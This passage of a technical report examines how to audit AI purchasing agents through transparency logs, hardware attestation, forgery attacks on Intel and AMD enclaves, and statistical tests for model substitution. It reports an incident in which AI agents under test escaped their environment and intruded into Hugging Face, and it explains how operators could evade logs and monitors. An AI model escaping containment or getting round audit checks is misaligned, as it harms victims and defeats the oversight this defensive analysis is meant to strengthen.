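2. The service checks the signature and applies its published registration policy.
3. It adds the signed record to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the record is there.
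4. The auditor checks the receipt with the service's public key, without having to contact the service.

The sample receipt in the standard is for a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, as in the Merkle tree above. The service must keep its log append-only, must not show different logs to different readers, and must keep enough information for auditors to repeat its checks. However, Birkholz and colleagues let each service choose its data structure, and they require inclusion proofs but make consistency proofs optional. An auditor should therefore ask whether a service provides consistency proofs before relying on it to expose a rewritten log. Someone with access to the full log can also replay it and compare it with old receipts.

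A receipt proves only that the software company signed the record and the service logged it, not that the record is true. The log can also list records in a different order from the one in which the company signed them. If someone steals the service's signing key, the service may roll its log back to a point before the theft and sign new receipts with a new key. The company would then need to re-register any genuine payment records from after that point, so it should keep its own copies.

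The company can also decide which records to submit. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This gives the company a reason to submit a statement it must show to get something, such as payment, but not a record that nobody will ask for.

Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, adapts the design to agents. The operator must produce exactly one record for every "material action", which includes payments, contracts and access to regulated data. An independent custodian runs the transparency service. Each agent has its own hash chain, and the records have consecutive numbers:

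chain hash = SHA-256(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time of action ‖ agent's identifier)

Because the time and the identifier are in the chain hash, an auditor can check when an agent acted and in what order without seeing the contents of its records. For each record, the auditor confirms that the content matches its hash, the chain hash is correct, the signature is valid, and the record's number is one higher than the last. A log with its last two records cut off would pass all four checks, so the auditor needs the custodian's latest receipt to discover that they are missing.

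The custodian also rejects any record that arrives more than 300 seconds after the operator's software captured the action. This limits the operator to five minutes for altering a record only if the capture time is accurate. The operator's own software supplies that time, so it could hold back a record for an hour and then give it a later time. The payment service's receipt would expose the false time if the receipt had its own timestamp.

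A gap in the numbers gives evidence of a suppressed record only if the software that captures records had already assigned that record a number. If the software ignores a payment completely, the next payment gets the next number, and there is no gap. Emirdag argues that gaps give evidence of suppressed records even if an attacker controls this software, but that isn't true of payments the software ignores.

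The custodian has to be independent of the operator, because the protection disappears if one organisation is both. Emirdag also acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who collude can invent, suppress or change records without being noticed by anyone who has only that custodian's receipts. SCITT allows each record to be registered with a second service as well, and both services would then have to collude with the operator. The profile is an individual draft, not a standard, and its first version expires on 15 October 2026.

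### The Agent Authenticator's log

In Ganesan's design, the services an agent uses also serve as witnesses. The Agent Authenticator writes a record each time it signs or refuses a request. The record lists the agent, the mandate, the action, its target and whether the authenticator allowed it. The authenticator includes the latest hash of its log with every signed request.

Suppose record 12 is a payment and record 13 is a login to the timber supplier's website. The supplier receives a hash that depends on record 12, even though the supplier was not involved in the payment. If the software company later removes record 12 and rebuilds the chain, the new chain will not contain the hash that the supplier received. To hide the deletion, the company would have to persuade the supplier to change its records too.

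This works only if the services keep the hashes and somebody collects and compares them. Otherwise, a modified authenticator could keep a separate chain for each service, and each service would see a log that looked complete. Ganesan therefore has the authenticator periodically register its latest hash with a SCITT service. The authenticator should also sign the hash, because Ganesan's list of signed fields does not include it and a runtime that forwards the request could replace an unsigned hash.

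The authenticator also signs a heartbeat, a regular message showing that it is still running. If it sent one every minute and an administrator stopped it for 20 minutes, about 20 heartbeats would be missing. The heartbeats need to go to someone outside the company who knows when to expect them. A network failure would also interrupt them, so missing heartbeats call for an investigation but don't prove misconduct. Ganesan calls the log "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof" because an administrator can stop the authenticator but cannot hide the interruption.

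While the authenticator is off, the agent cannot get new signatures, so it cannot pay through a service that requires them. It can still change files on its own machine, because those changes never need the authenticator. The runtime can report these changes for the log, and the authenticator labels them as reported by the runtime.

### Restarting a TEE from an old saved state

To continue after a restart, a program in a TEE has to save its state on a disk that the host controls. Encryption stops the host from reading or changing the saved file, but the host can still carry out a rollback attack by keeping an old copy and putting it back later.

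Suppose the runtime saves its state on Tuesday, when it has paid 2,750 euros in four payments and its latest hash is 62. By Thursday it has paid 4,500 euros. Somebody with control of the host stops the machine, restores Tuesday's file and restarts the runtime. The file decrypts because the approved runtime encrypted it. The runtime then allows another 2,250 euros of spending, so the total can reach 6,750 euros despite the limit of 5,000. The log also continues from hash 62 with a new fifth entry, omitting Wednesday's and Thursday's payments.

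Remote attestation does not reveal the attack, because the machine is running the approved build. A nonce shows that the hardware report is new, but the saved state may still be old. Forward-secure signing can also fail if the saved file contains Tuesday's signing key, because restoring the file brings back a key that the recorder later destroyed in memory.

One defence uses a hardware counter that can only go up, such as those in a TPM. Each time the runtime saves its state to a file, it raises the counter and stores the new value in the file. If the file contains 4 but the counter reads 7 at the next start, the file is old and the runtime stops. A power cut between saving the file and raising the counter can also make the two values differ, so designers need a safe way to recover. TPM counters are also slow, and frequent writes can wear out their memory.

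The runtime can ask a witness for the latest entry count and hash before it signs anything. The request must include a nonce, or the host could replay an old answer. If the witness has recorded seven entries and the restored log has four, the runtime stops. A rollback to the seventh entry would still go undetected if the witness had not yet received the eighth. The witness also helps if somebody starts two machines from the same saved file. It accepts whichever machine's fifth entry arrives first and rejects a different fifth entry from the other.

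The spending limit survives a rollback anyway if the payment service checks its own running total.

### Entries that nobody wrote

| Check | Alteration | Truncation | Split view | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain that the operator holds and signs | Only by someone without the signing key | No | No | No |
| Forward-secure signing | In periods before a break-in, if nobody kept the old keys | Partly, with a signed marker for each period | No | No |
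| Merkle tree, with one auditor who keeps old roots | In entries under those roots | In entries under those roots | No | No |
| Independent witnesses | In entries they have covered | In entries they have covered | Yes, if readers require enough of their signatures | No |
| Comparison with the payment service's list | In the payment details | For payments | For payments | For payments |

The log in the example contains four payments totaling 2,750 euros. If the payment service lists five payments and a total of 3,230 euros, the log lacks one payment of 480 euros.

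The payment service can also prevent some omissions by refusing any order that arrives without a transparency service's receipt for that exact order. The runtime then has to log the payment before making it and add the result in a second entry. If the second entry never arrives, the auditor sees an order without a result and can ask the payment service what happened. But no payments go through while the transparency service is unavailable.

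This does not work for actions that involve no outside service. If the agent copies the furniture maker's price list to another folder, no supplier or bank has a record of it. The auditor then depends on measured code to record every file access.

An incident in July 2026 shows that an agent's log can be incomplete when investigators need it. While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, they escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an analysis of "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. Eleven days later, the company's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), was more cautious. According to the summary reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*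 (2026), the investigators retrieved only "some of the agent logs". The reconstruction covers the roughly 17,600 actions they could recover, so the true number may be higher.

The logs came from an outside machine that served as a base for the attack. The investigators matched the entries with Hugging Face's platform logs, much as an auditor would compare the agent's log with the payment service's list. They also deciphered most of the encrypted commands. Nothing in the summary suggests that anyone had falsified the logs, so the incident is evidence of loss rather than tampering.

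Kuan cites the incident as a reason to use tools like halo-record. A hash chain on the outside machine would not have recovered lost entries, and anyone with administrator access to that machine could have rebuilt the chain. If OpenAI had kept a log of the agents' actions and sent the log's entry count to an outside witness, the investigators could at least have worked out how many entries were missing.

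## When the hardware evidence itself is forged

All the checks so far depend on the attesting component signing only true statements. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published five ways to produce false evidence with Intel or AMD server processors, and a sixth attack that reads protected data without forging anything.

### What false evidence gets past

Suppose the software company has extracted the attestation key from an AMD processor. It runs a modified runtime on an ordinary server with no protected memory and forges a hardware report, which it signs with the stolen key. The report covers the verifier's new nonce and the modified runtime's public key. It lists the approved build's measurement and the firmware version that belongs to the stolen key. The signature is valid and the certificates lead to AMD's root key, so the first five of the six checks pass.

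The sixth check, the payment service's own rules, does not rely on the processor, so the limits on supplier, total and time still hold. But the company can turn an invoice for 480 euros into a payment of 4,800 euros if the payment stays within those limits.

Other parties would accept the report too. A key service would encrypt the agent's API key with the modified runtime's public key, and the furniture maker would send its confidential price list to an unprotected server.

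If the hardware report behind an action record could be a forgery, the record is only the software company's own claim, even though its signature and hash chain still verify. An SEV-SNP report has no date field, so a company that stole a key in September could forge a report for a payment it made in June. The auditor can rule this out only if somebody outside the company, such as a transparency service, received the record or its hash in June. Even then, the key may have been stolen before June without anyone noticing. The payment service's receipts are as reliable as before because they never depended on the processor.

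An attacker can also leave the key in the chip and make the hardware produce a false measurement, which the processor then signs with its genuine key. To the payment service, this report looks the same as one signed with a stolen key. But the processor signs false reports only while the attack works on that machine, so fixing the vulnerability makes its later reports trustworthy. A firmware update can't make a stolen key secret again, and the key works on any computer until the manufacturer revokes its certificate.

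### Attacks by a host that uses only software

AMD designed SEV-SNP for customers who do not trust the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) or the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine). A cloud administrator can change both without physical access to the server, and attacks through either fall within AMD's threat model.

When SEV-SNP starts, AMD's secure processor fills in a table in main memory that records who owns each page and what they may do with it. The hardware checks this table before allowing an access. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, showed that a malicious BIOS could misdirect some of the secure processor's writes. SEV-SNP then started without detecting that the table was wrong, and the host could read and change a virtual machine's memory, switch on debugging and forge attestation reports.

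AMD lets motherboard makers' firmware configure part of the chip's internal routing because the makers know which components they have connected. The secure processor checks the result, but the check missed this case. The researchers could not study Intel's equivalent because Intel does not document it, so the lack of a similar result for Intel is only weak evidence that its chips are safer.

The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and it became public in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that they confirmed it on Zen 5 and that AMD's advisory also lists firmware updates for the two previous designs, Zen 3 and Zen 4.

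*Mior* (2026) corrupts the same table by redirecting the secure processor's reads and writes to an attacker-controlled device. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attack let the host read and write a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, which then received valid reports describing the harmless software. The team tested one Zen 5 chip and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

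Mior is a separate flaw from Fabricked, so the fix for Fabricked does not address it. An earlier attack, RMPocalypse, made public in October 2025, also corrupted the table at start-up. Three attacks on this step have appeared in little more than a year, so a firmware version that looks safe today may soon turn out to be vulnerable.

Skyfall, an attack that became public in the same week as Mior, exposes a protected machine's data without altering the hardware evidence. *SKYFALL* describes how a hypervisor can recover data that the machine has left in the processor's cache. The researchers extracted a disk-encryption key from a test machine, although they had modified its kernel to pause at the right moment. If a host recovered the purchasing agent's identity key this way, the host could sign payments on another computer while the approved runtime kept producing accurate reports.

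BadFuse is the only one of the four software attacks that steals the root seed from which the chip derives its attestation key, the VCEK. Shen and Qin used it on Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. An attacker who has the seed can sign a report that lists any firmware version. The chip prevents software from reading the seed directly, but Shen and Qin recovered it by using software to alter the place where the chip stores it.

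AMD replied in April 2026 that an internal expert did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack first needs another flaw, which AMD had disclosed in 2021. Later firmware has a higher version number, but an operator can install the old firmware on its own machine, extract the seed and then sign reports that claim the new version. AMD's reply would be convincing only if attackers had to find a machine that its owner had not updated.

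Shen and Qin's proposed remedies mostly involve the chip's design or its boot ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. Each extraction yields the seed of only one chip, but that is enough for an operator to forge its own evidence.

### Attacks by someone who can reach the machine

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built one from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and used it to record encrypted traffic between the processor and memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system.

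The attack works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer who learns which ciphertext stands for "yes" can read every later answer without the encryption key. Similar repetitions during a signing operation can reveal the signing key. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, compared with a terabyte on servers.

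The researchers extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys from an Intel machine that passed as fully up to date. They could then certify their own keys and sign a TDX report for any software on any computer. They also presented an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own and ran GPU work without protection. The hash that normally links the two reports doesn't prevent this, because a forger can put any hash in the processor's report.

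The researchers recovered signing keys from a program inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, even with a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. They did not extract AMD's attestation key. The agent's identity key is the same kind of signing key as the ones they recovered, so it faces the same risk as with Skyfall.

One target was Secret, a blockchain system in which every participating server holds the same master key. Breaking into one server exposed the whole network's confidential data. A key service that releases one API key to 20 machines has a similar problem, because an attacker can steal the key from the least protected machine.

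*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents a device that can discard a write to memory, whereas TEE.fail only reads memory traffic. The parts cost $159, not counting design work and assembly. Server processors can confirm that data decrypts correctly, but not that it is the latest version. If the runtime raised the agent's spending total from 2,750 to 3,230 euros and the device discarded that write, the runtime would next read 2,750 and have no sign of a problem.

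On Intel TDX, the researchers used discarded writes to take control of protected memory. They replaced the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a legitimate one, and Intel's firmware produced a valid report containing the false value. TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity protection did not prevent this. That mode stops an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine, but it is little help to the payment service, which has to guard against an operator that falsifies its own virtual machine's measurement.

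Installing the device takes minutes, and the rest of the attack needs only software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that earlier devices had to slow down current server memory. DDRop runs at full speed, so an administrator watching for a slowdown would not notice it. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD is more limited, and the researchers report forged evidence only for TDX.

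| Attack | Processors | Access needed | Equipment cost | Forged evidence? | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel | None |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD Zen 5; AMD also lists updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | None | Yes | Firmware updates |
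| BadFuse (May 2026) | AMD Milan, which uses Zen 3 | Control of the host and its firmware | None | Yes, for any firmware version | None |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Yes, on Intel TDX | None |
| Mior (November 2026) | AMD Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a device such as a graphics card | Only the device | Yes | AMD firmware dated August; update for server makers planned for December |
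| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD EPYC server processors | Control of the hypervisor | None | No, but it can expose keys | Microcode dated August; update for server makers planned for November |

### Physical attacks and the manufacturers' threat models

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's view that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* had already taken this position on an earlier attack. SC Media reports that both manufacturers responded to DDRop in the same way.

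A later change of policy would not help existing customers much. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory.

The manufacturers protect against some physical attacks. For example, memory encryption stops a thief who removes a memory module from reading it elsewhere. But they don't claim to protect against active tampering, such as inserting a device into a running server. They expect the data centre to prevent that with locks, guards and staff checks.

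Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. His objection is strong when a customer uses a TEE to keep data from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the server. It is weaker in the payment example, because the payment service is mainly concerned about the software company, which rents a virtual machine and normally has no physical access to the server.

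That changes if the software company moves the agent to a server in its own office. The hardware report looks the same, because it identifies the processor and software but not the owner or location. The company now has as much time as it likes with the machine, and the manufacturers exclude from their protections the attacker the payment service wants to stop. This exclusion reasonably describes what the chips can do, but it means that an ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP report should not convince anyone who distrusts the machine's owner.

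Some blockchain networks have this problem because they let strangers join with their own servers. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, uses TDX so that users do not have to trust the server operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

Renting from a cloud provider reduces the risk but does not remove it. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that a technician could install an interposer, someone could tamper with parts during delivery, or a government could compel access.

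### What a relying party can require

A good forgery looks like a genuine report, so examining the report more closely won't reveal the forgery. The payment service can instead reduce the number of people able to forge reports and limit what they gain by it.

Requiring a minimum firmware version works against Fabricked and should work against Mior once the update is available. This depends on the fix raising a version number that the attestation report includes, which the verifier should confirm. A minimum version does not stop BadFuse, TEE.fail or DDRop.

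The payment service also has to decide what to do while an update is pending. The Hacker News reported Mior in mid-November, when AMD still planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. If the service requires the fix immediately, the agent cannot pay anyone until its cloud provider installs the update. If the service doesn't require it yet, it accepts evidence that a malicious host might be able to forge. It could accept that evidence but lower the payment limit, for example from 5,000 euros to 500, and refer larger payments to the furniture maker's manager.

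**Excluding affected processors** works well against BadFuse. AMD has a separate root key for each product generation, so a verifier that stops trusting Milan's root key rejects every report from a Milan chip. A stolen Milan seed cannot produce a valid signature for a newer generation. But excluding every processor that TEE.fail and DDRop affect would leave almost no current Intel or AMD servers.

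Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only individual processors known to be in secure places. An operator who extracts a key from a chip at home cannot use it to imitate an accepted one. On AMD hardware, this works with VCEK certificates but not with VLEK certificates, which do not identify the individual chip.

Short validity periods for the verifier's results limit how long a forger can continue after a stolen key is revoked. Suppose AMD revokes the key's certificate at noon, and the verifier accepted a forged report at 11:59. If the payment service relies on results for 24 hours, the forger can continue until 11:59 the next day. With a five-minute limit, the forger has until 12:04. The limit makes no difference before the revocation, because someone with the key can sign new evidence whenever the verifier asks for it.

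**Evidence from independent sources** forces an attacker to defeat more than one system. The payment service could require a second machine, with a processor from another manufacturer, to check and sign each payment. A flaw in AMD's start-up procedure would not affect an Intel machine. But a software company that owned both machines could attack both. The NVIDIA example also shows that a second report adds nothing if the attacker can forge the link to the first.

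The best independent evidence for a payment comes from outside the hardware. If the furniture maker sends its signed purchase order directly to the payment service, the service can reject an inflated payment even if every hardware report is false.

### Proof of Cloud

Physical attacks are much harder in a guarded data centre, so a relying party may want proof that the machine is in one. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combine the processor's report with a TPM quote that can be traced to the cloud provider. They built a version for Intel TDX on Google Cloud.

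On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the provider runs a virtual TPM, which is a software version of the chip, and certifies its keys. The check has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce.
2. The virtual machine obtains a TDX report and a quote from the virtual TPM, both covering the nonce.
3. The verifier follows the TDX certificates to Intel and the TPM certificates to the cloud provider.
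4. It compares the measurements in the two documents.

The measurements should agree because the TPM and the processor both recorded how the virtual machine started:

| TPM registers | TDX register | What both record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MRTD | The virtual machine's firmware |
| 1 and 7 | RTMR0 | Firmware data and settings |
| 2–5 | RTMR1 | The operating system's kernel and start-up parameters |
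| 8–15 | RTMR2 | Programs loaded by the operating system |

The raw values do not always match directly, because one TDX register can correspond to several TPM registers. In that case, software in the virtual machine has to calculate comparable values from the TPM's list of start-up events.

If the two documents disagree, at least one does not describe this virtual machine. Agreement is less conclusive, because two machines that start the same software can produce the same measurements. An operator could run the agent at home and forward the TPM requests to a machine in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues consider this a serious threat when a customer rents a whole physical server and installs its own host software.

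Rented physical servers allow a stronger link between the TDX report and the provider's hardware. When the server starts, Intel's measured-launch technology records measurements of the host software, including the virtual TPM, in the server's physical TPM. The physical TPM releases the virtual TPM's signing key only if those measurements are correct. The protected virtual machine puts the hash of the matching public key in its TDX report. The verifier can then check that the TPM quote was signed by the key whose hash is in the report, and that this key belongs to a server the provider has certified.

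Rezabek and colleagues prove that their design prevents relaying, but they assume that the attacker cannot forge hardware signatures. An operator with an Intel key stolen from another machine could forge them. The operator could rent a real cloud machine, start the approved build there, obtain a genuine TPM quote and forge a matching TDX report.

Two additions would make this attack harder. The first is to require the TPM quote to cover the agent's public key. The approved build on the rented machine would then request a quote only for its own key, not for the operator's. The second is for the provider to publish a list of its processors, which could be checked against the unique chip identifier in each TDX report. A key stolen from a processor not on the list would then fail the check. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting both location checks and lists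 of approved processors.

The method does not yet work with the AMD machine in the payment example. SEV-SNP has no registers to record what loads after launch, so there is too little to compare with the TPM's measurements.

Proof of Cloud also requires the payment service to trust more parties. The TPM has to be genuine, so the service must trust its manufacturer as well as Intel. The cloud provider needs more trust, because it has to keep attackers away from its servers, certify only TPMs in its own data centres and make sure a server's keys are erased before the server leaves. On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the provider also has to run the virtual TPM honestly. The design does not rely on the provider to keep secrets, so the agent should store none in the virtual TPM. If the TPM evidence is false, the payment service still has whatever assurance the TDX report gives.

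Rezabek and colleagues justify trusting the provider by arguing that it would lose far more in reputation and revenue by tampering with its own servers than it could gain. This argument is plausible for the company as a whole but weaker for a bribed technician, who does not bear the company's losses, and for a secret court order, which may never become public.

Adding the cloud provider is probably a good trade for the payment service, because the provider has little reason to help the software company inflate a timber invoice. The benefit disappears if the cloud provider also operates the agent, because it would then be certifying the location of its own machine.

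## What the operator still controls

If the hardware works as intended and nobody has stolen an attestation key, the software company can't read the purchasing agent's identity key, and a changed build produces a different measurement. But the company still decides when the runtime starts, which documents reach it and which build replaces it.

### The remaining powers

| Power | How the software company could misuse it | What limits the damage |
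|---|---|---|
| Stopping and starting | It shuts the agent down before a payment is due | The furniture maker can pay by another route |
| Choosing inputs | It delivers an invoice but withholds the correction | The furniture maker sends signed purchase orders directly to the payment service |
| Approving updates | It installs a build that handles invoices differently | Somebody outside the company controls the reference values |
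| Restoring old memory | It returns the agent to its state before a payment | An outside witness or a hardware counter exposes the rollback |
| Running a second copy | It runs two agents, each with its own 5,000-euro allowance | The payment service keeps one running total |

Chantasantitam and colleagues accept some of these powers in their threat model for PAL\*M. The attacker controls the host, which creates the virtual machine and carries its messages, and denial of service is out of scope. The host can't alter a signed message, but it can delay or discard one. If the timber supplier mistakenly sends a signed invoice for 4,800 euros and corrects it an hour later, the software company could deliver only the first invoice, and every signature that the runtime checks would still be valid.

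The company can also combine these powers to rerun the model until it approves an invoice. A model's choices are partly random, so the same invoice can lead to different decisions. Suppose the model approves a doubtful invoice 5% of the time. The company starts the approved runtime from a saved state, stops it if the model refuses, and tries again. The chance of at least one approval in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The successful run produces a genuine hardware report and an accurate log of that run.

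The approved runtime could expose the retries by registering each attempt with an outside witness before calling the model. Alternatively, the payment service could choose the random seed for each invoice, so every retry would give nearly the same answer.

### Why a model cannot check its own runtime

A model can't check its runtime on its own before proposing a payment, because the runtime supplies everything the model reads and carries everything it writes.

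Suppose the model generates a nonce and calls a tool that requests an attestation. A modified runtime could return the words "approved build" without contacting any hardware. It could also send the nonce to an honest machine and return that machine's genuine report. If the model still output a warning, the runtime could remove it from the conversation before the model's next turn.

The model would gain little by checking the signature itself. The calculation involves numbers of more than 100 digits, and the model would have to write out the steps as text, which the runtime could alter. Even a correct calculation would show only that some genuine machine had signed the report. To link the report to the machine it was running on, the model would need a secret that the software running it could not read. It has no such secret because that software has access to the weights and the whole conversation.

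If a provider runs the model on its own servers, the provider can check the agent's runtime and refuse requests from unapproved builds. This protects the model from a modified runtime only if the provider is honest, which the model can't check. If the model's output includes a claim that it has verified its runtime, the payment service should trust that claim no more than one from the runtime itself.

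### Weights are not an identity

A hash of the weights identifies a file, which any number of operators can run. *API-TAIL* covered 21 endpoints offering Qwen3.8-27B and 16 offering Gemma-4-31B-it, all through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers. Some endpoints used lower-precision weights or ignored the requested temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. One added its own system prompt, according to its documentation. The paper's test flagged that endpoint as a possible substitute in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% of those with long ones.

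Attestation identifies a running instance more precisely. If two machines start the same approved build, their measurements match, but each creates its own identity key. When the furniture maker's manager signs a mandate for one instance's key, the other instance cannot use that mandate.

The agent's identity can still be hard to track over time. After a restart, the agent may have the same weights, prompt and memory but a new key. Whether the payment service treats it as the same agent depends on who may issue a credential for that key. If the software company can issue that credential alone, it can also move the agent's name to a different build.

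### The agent that controlled its own social-media account

Developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project linked to the Ethereum research group Flashbots, built TEE_HEE, an agent for the social network X. In an October 2024 experiment, they tried to give the agent an account that they could not use themselves. Nous Research gives the agent's release date as 29 October.

Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains the difficulty. A developer who has seen a password can promise not to use it but can't prove that they have forgotten it. The developers therefore let software in an Intel TDX virtual machine take over the accounts:

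1. They gave the software the address and password of an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one it had generated itself.
2. It logged in to X through an automated browser, changed that password too, and made the email account the contact address.
3. It removed any phone number, connected apps and existing sessions, since each could have let the developers back in.
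4. It obtained an access token and used it to post every 30 minutes.

The email provider mattered because anyone who can read a password-reset email can take over the X account. The developers chose Cock.li, which let them set up an account that nobody could recover through the normal process if the password was lost.

Immediately after the password change, the machine produced a hardware report with the name of the X account in its user data. Followers could compare the report's measurement with one they computed from the published code, although Nous Research's post had "TODO" in place of several links needed for this.

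The developers could still stop the agent by switching off its only machine. They had also written the code and decided what the agent would do. After seven days, the software would print the credentials to a debug log so the developers could recover the account. The hardware report could therefore support the claim that the agent alone controlled the account for one week, and anyone reading a later post needed to know when the agent had started.

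The report did not establish which model wrote the posts. The agent sent its requests to OpenRouter, and the developers acknowledged that they were trusting OpenRouter to run the right model.

X could also suspend the account, cancel the access token or reset the password, because its own servers decide who may log in. Cock.li's administrators could probably have read a password-reset message. The agent had exclusive control only in relation to its developers, so Nous Research's phrase "exclusive ownership" overstates its control. Nous Research suggests that platforms could run part of their login systems in attested hardware. Outsiders could then check those systems too, but the platform would still decide which accounts to allow.

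The same procedure could keep the software company out of an account on the timber supplier's website. But if the machine failed and the runtime had not saved the password in encrypted form, the furniture maker would lose access too.

### Agents that call a closed model

If an agent calls a closed model, whose weights the provider keeps private, its runtime can still check the certificate of the provider's server and record exactly what it sent and received. This shows that the answer came from the provider, but not which model produced it. PAL\*M could supply evidence of which model was used only if the provider ran it on its own servers.

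*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists other ways a provider could save money undetected besides using a smaller model: lower-precision weights, a shorter context, less reasoning or a stored answer to a similar question.

Mistakes can have similar effects. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites faults at Anthropic that degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools. Such differences matter for a purchasing agent because it makes payments through tool calls.

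Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that models gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and that a system prompt could usually make them claim to be a different model. Classifiers that used only writing style could not distinguish original models from lower-precision versions, with accuracy between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

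### Why honest runs differ

Checking a model would be easy if the same input always gave the same output. But rounding makes the result depend on the order of additions. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first line, rounding removes each 0.4 separately. In the second, the two add up to 0.8 before rounding, which is enough to change the total.

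A busy model server groups requests into batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order in which the server adds numbers. That can slightly change the results, which can change one word and possibly every word after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that sent the same input to a Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model always used its highest-scoring word instead of sampling at random.

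Software can produce the same results each time on identical hardware by always adding numbers in the same order. But providers usually have several kinds of processor and change their software often, so outside checks have to allow for some variation that isn't caused by tampering.

### Statistical tests

*API-TAIL* measures how surprising a response would be if the claimed model had written it:

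score = (observed surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The test first chooses the temperature that best fits the whole set of responses, so that an unusual setting does not look like a different model. It then counts the responses that score above 3. In the main experiments, it raised an alarm if that count exceeded a limit of five to eight out of 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

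The auditor needs the claimed model's weights to calculate the scores, so the test can't check a closed model. It also rarely detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model served from its developer's own platform. On long responses, the detection rate was at most 7%, even with 400 requests.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents another test for open models, which compares each response with many that the auditor generates. In *API-TAIL*'s trials, this test never detected 10% substitution once it was calibrated to accept the range of settings that honest providers use. Those trials used a version adapted for the comparison, so the test's original developers might get better results.

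Chauvin and colleagues' method works on closed models because it only detects changes. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first words have nearly identical scores. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one word then appears every time. Rounding and nondeterminism make these ties more common, so here they help the auditor.

If an unchanged model answers a prompt with each of two words half the time, and the auditor sends the prompt three times, all three answers will match by chance one time in four. With five such prompts, the chance that this happens for every prompt is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

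Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. The method can't show whether the model was the right one when monitoring began, or distinguish a new model from a new system prompt.

Smaller changes become detectable when the API also returns the probabilities of possible words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that a one-token prompt and a one-token answer are enough to detect a single step of additional training. But many APIs do not return these probabilities.

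### Recomputing sampled outputs

An auditor who has the weights and the conversation can rerun the model. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, makes this practical even when the provider samples tokens at random. Many model servers add random noise to each candidate token's score and choose the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so an auditor with the same seed can reproduce it.

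Suppose the next token is either "480" or "4,800":

| Token | Model's score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4,800 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The model should choose "480". If the provider returned "4,800", the gap between the two tokens' totals is 2.3, far too large to come from rounding. If the totals had been 3.50 and 3.49, an honest provider might have chosen either token. In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

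The auditor can check a whole response in one pass, which is typically several times faster than generating it. Detecting lower-precision weights takes many tokens because each token gives only weak evidence. A single payment decision may therefore be too short to reveal such weights, although a change from "480" to "4,800" could stand out by itself.

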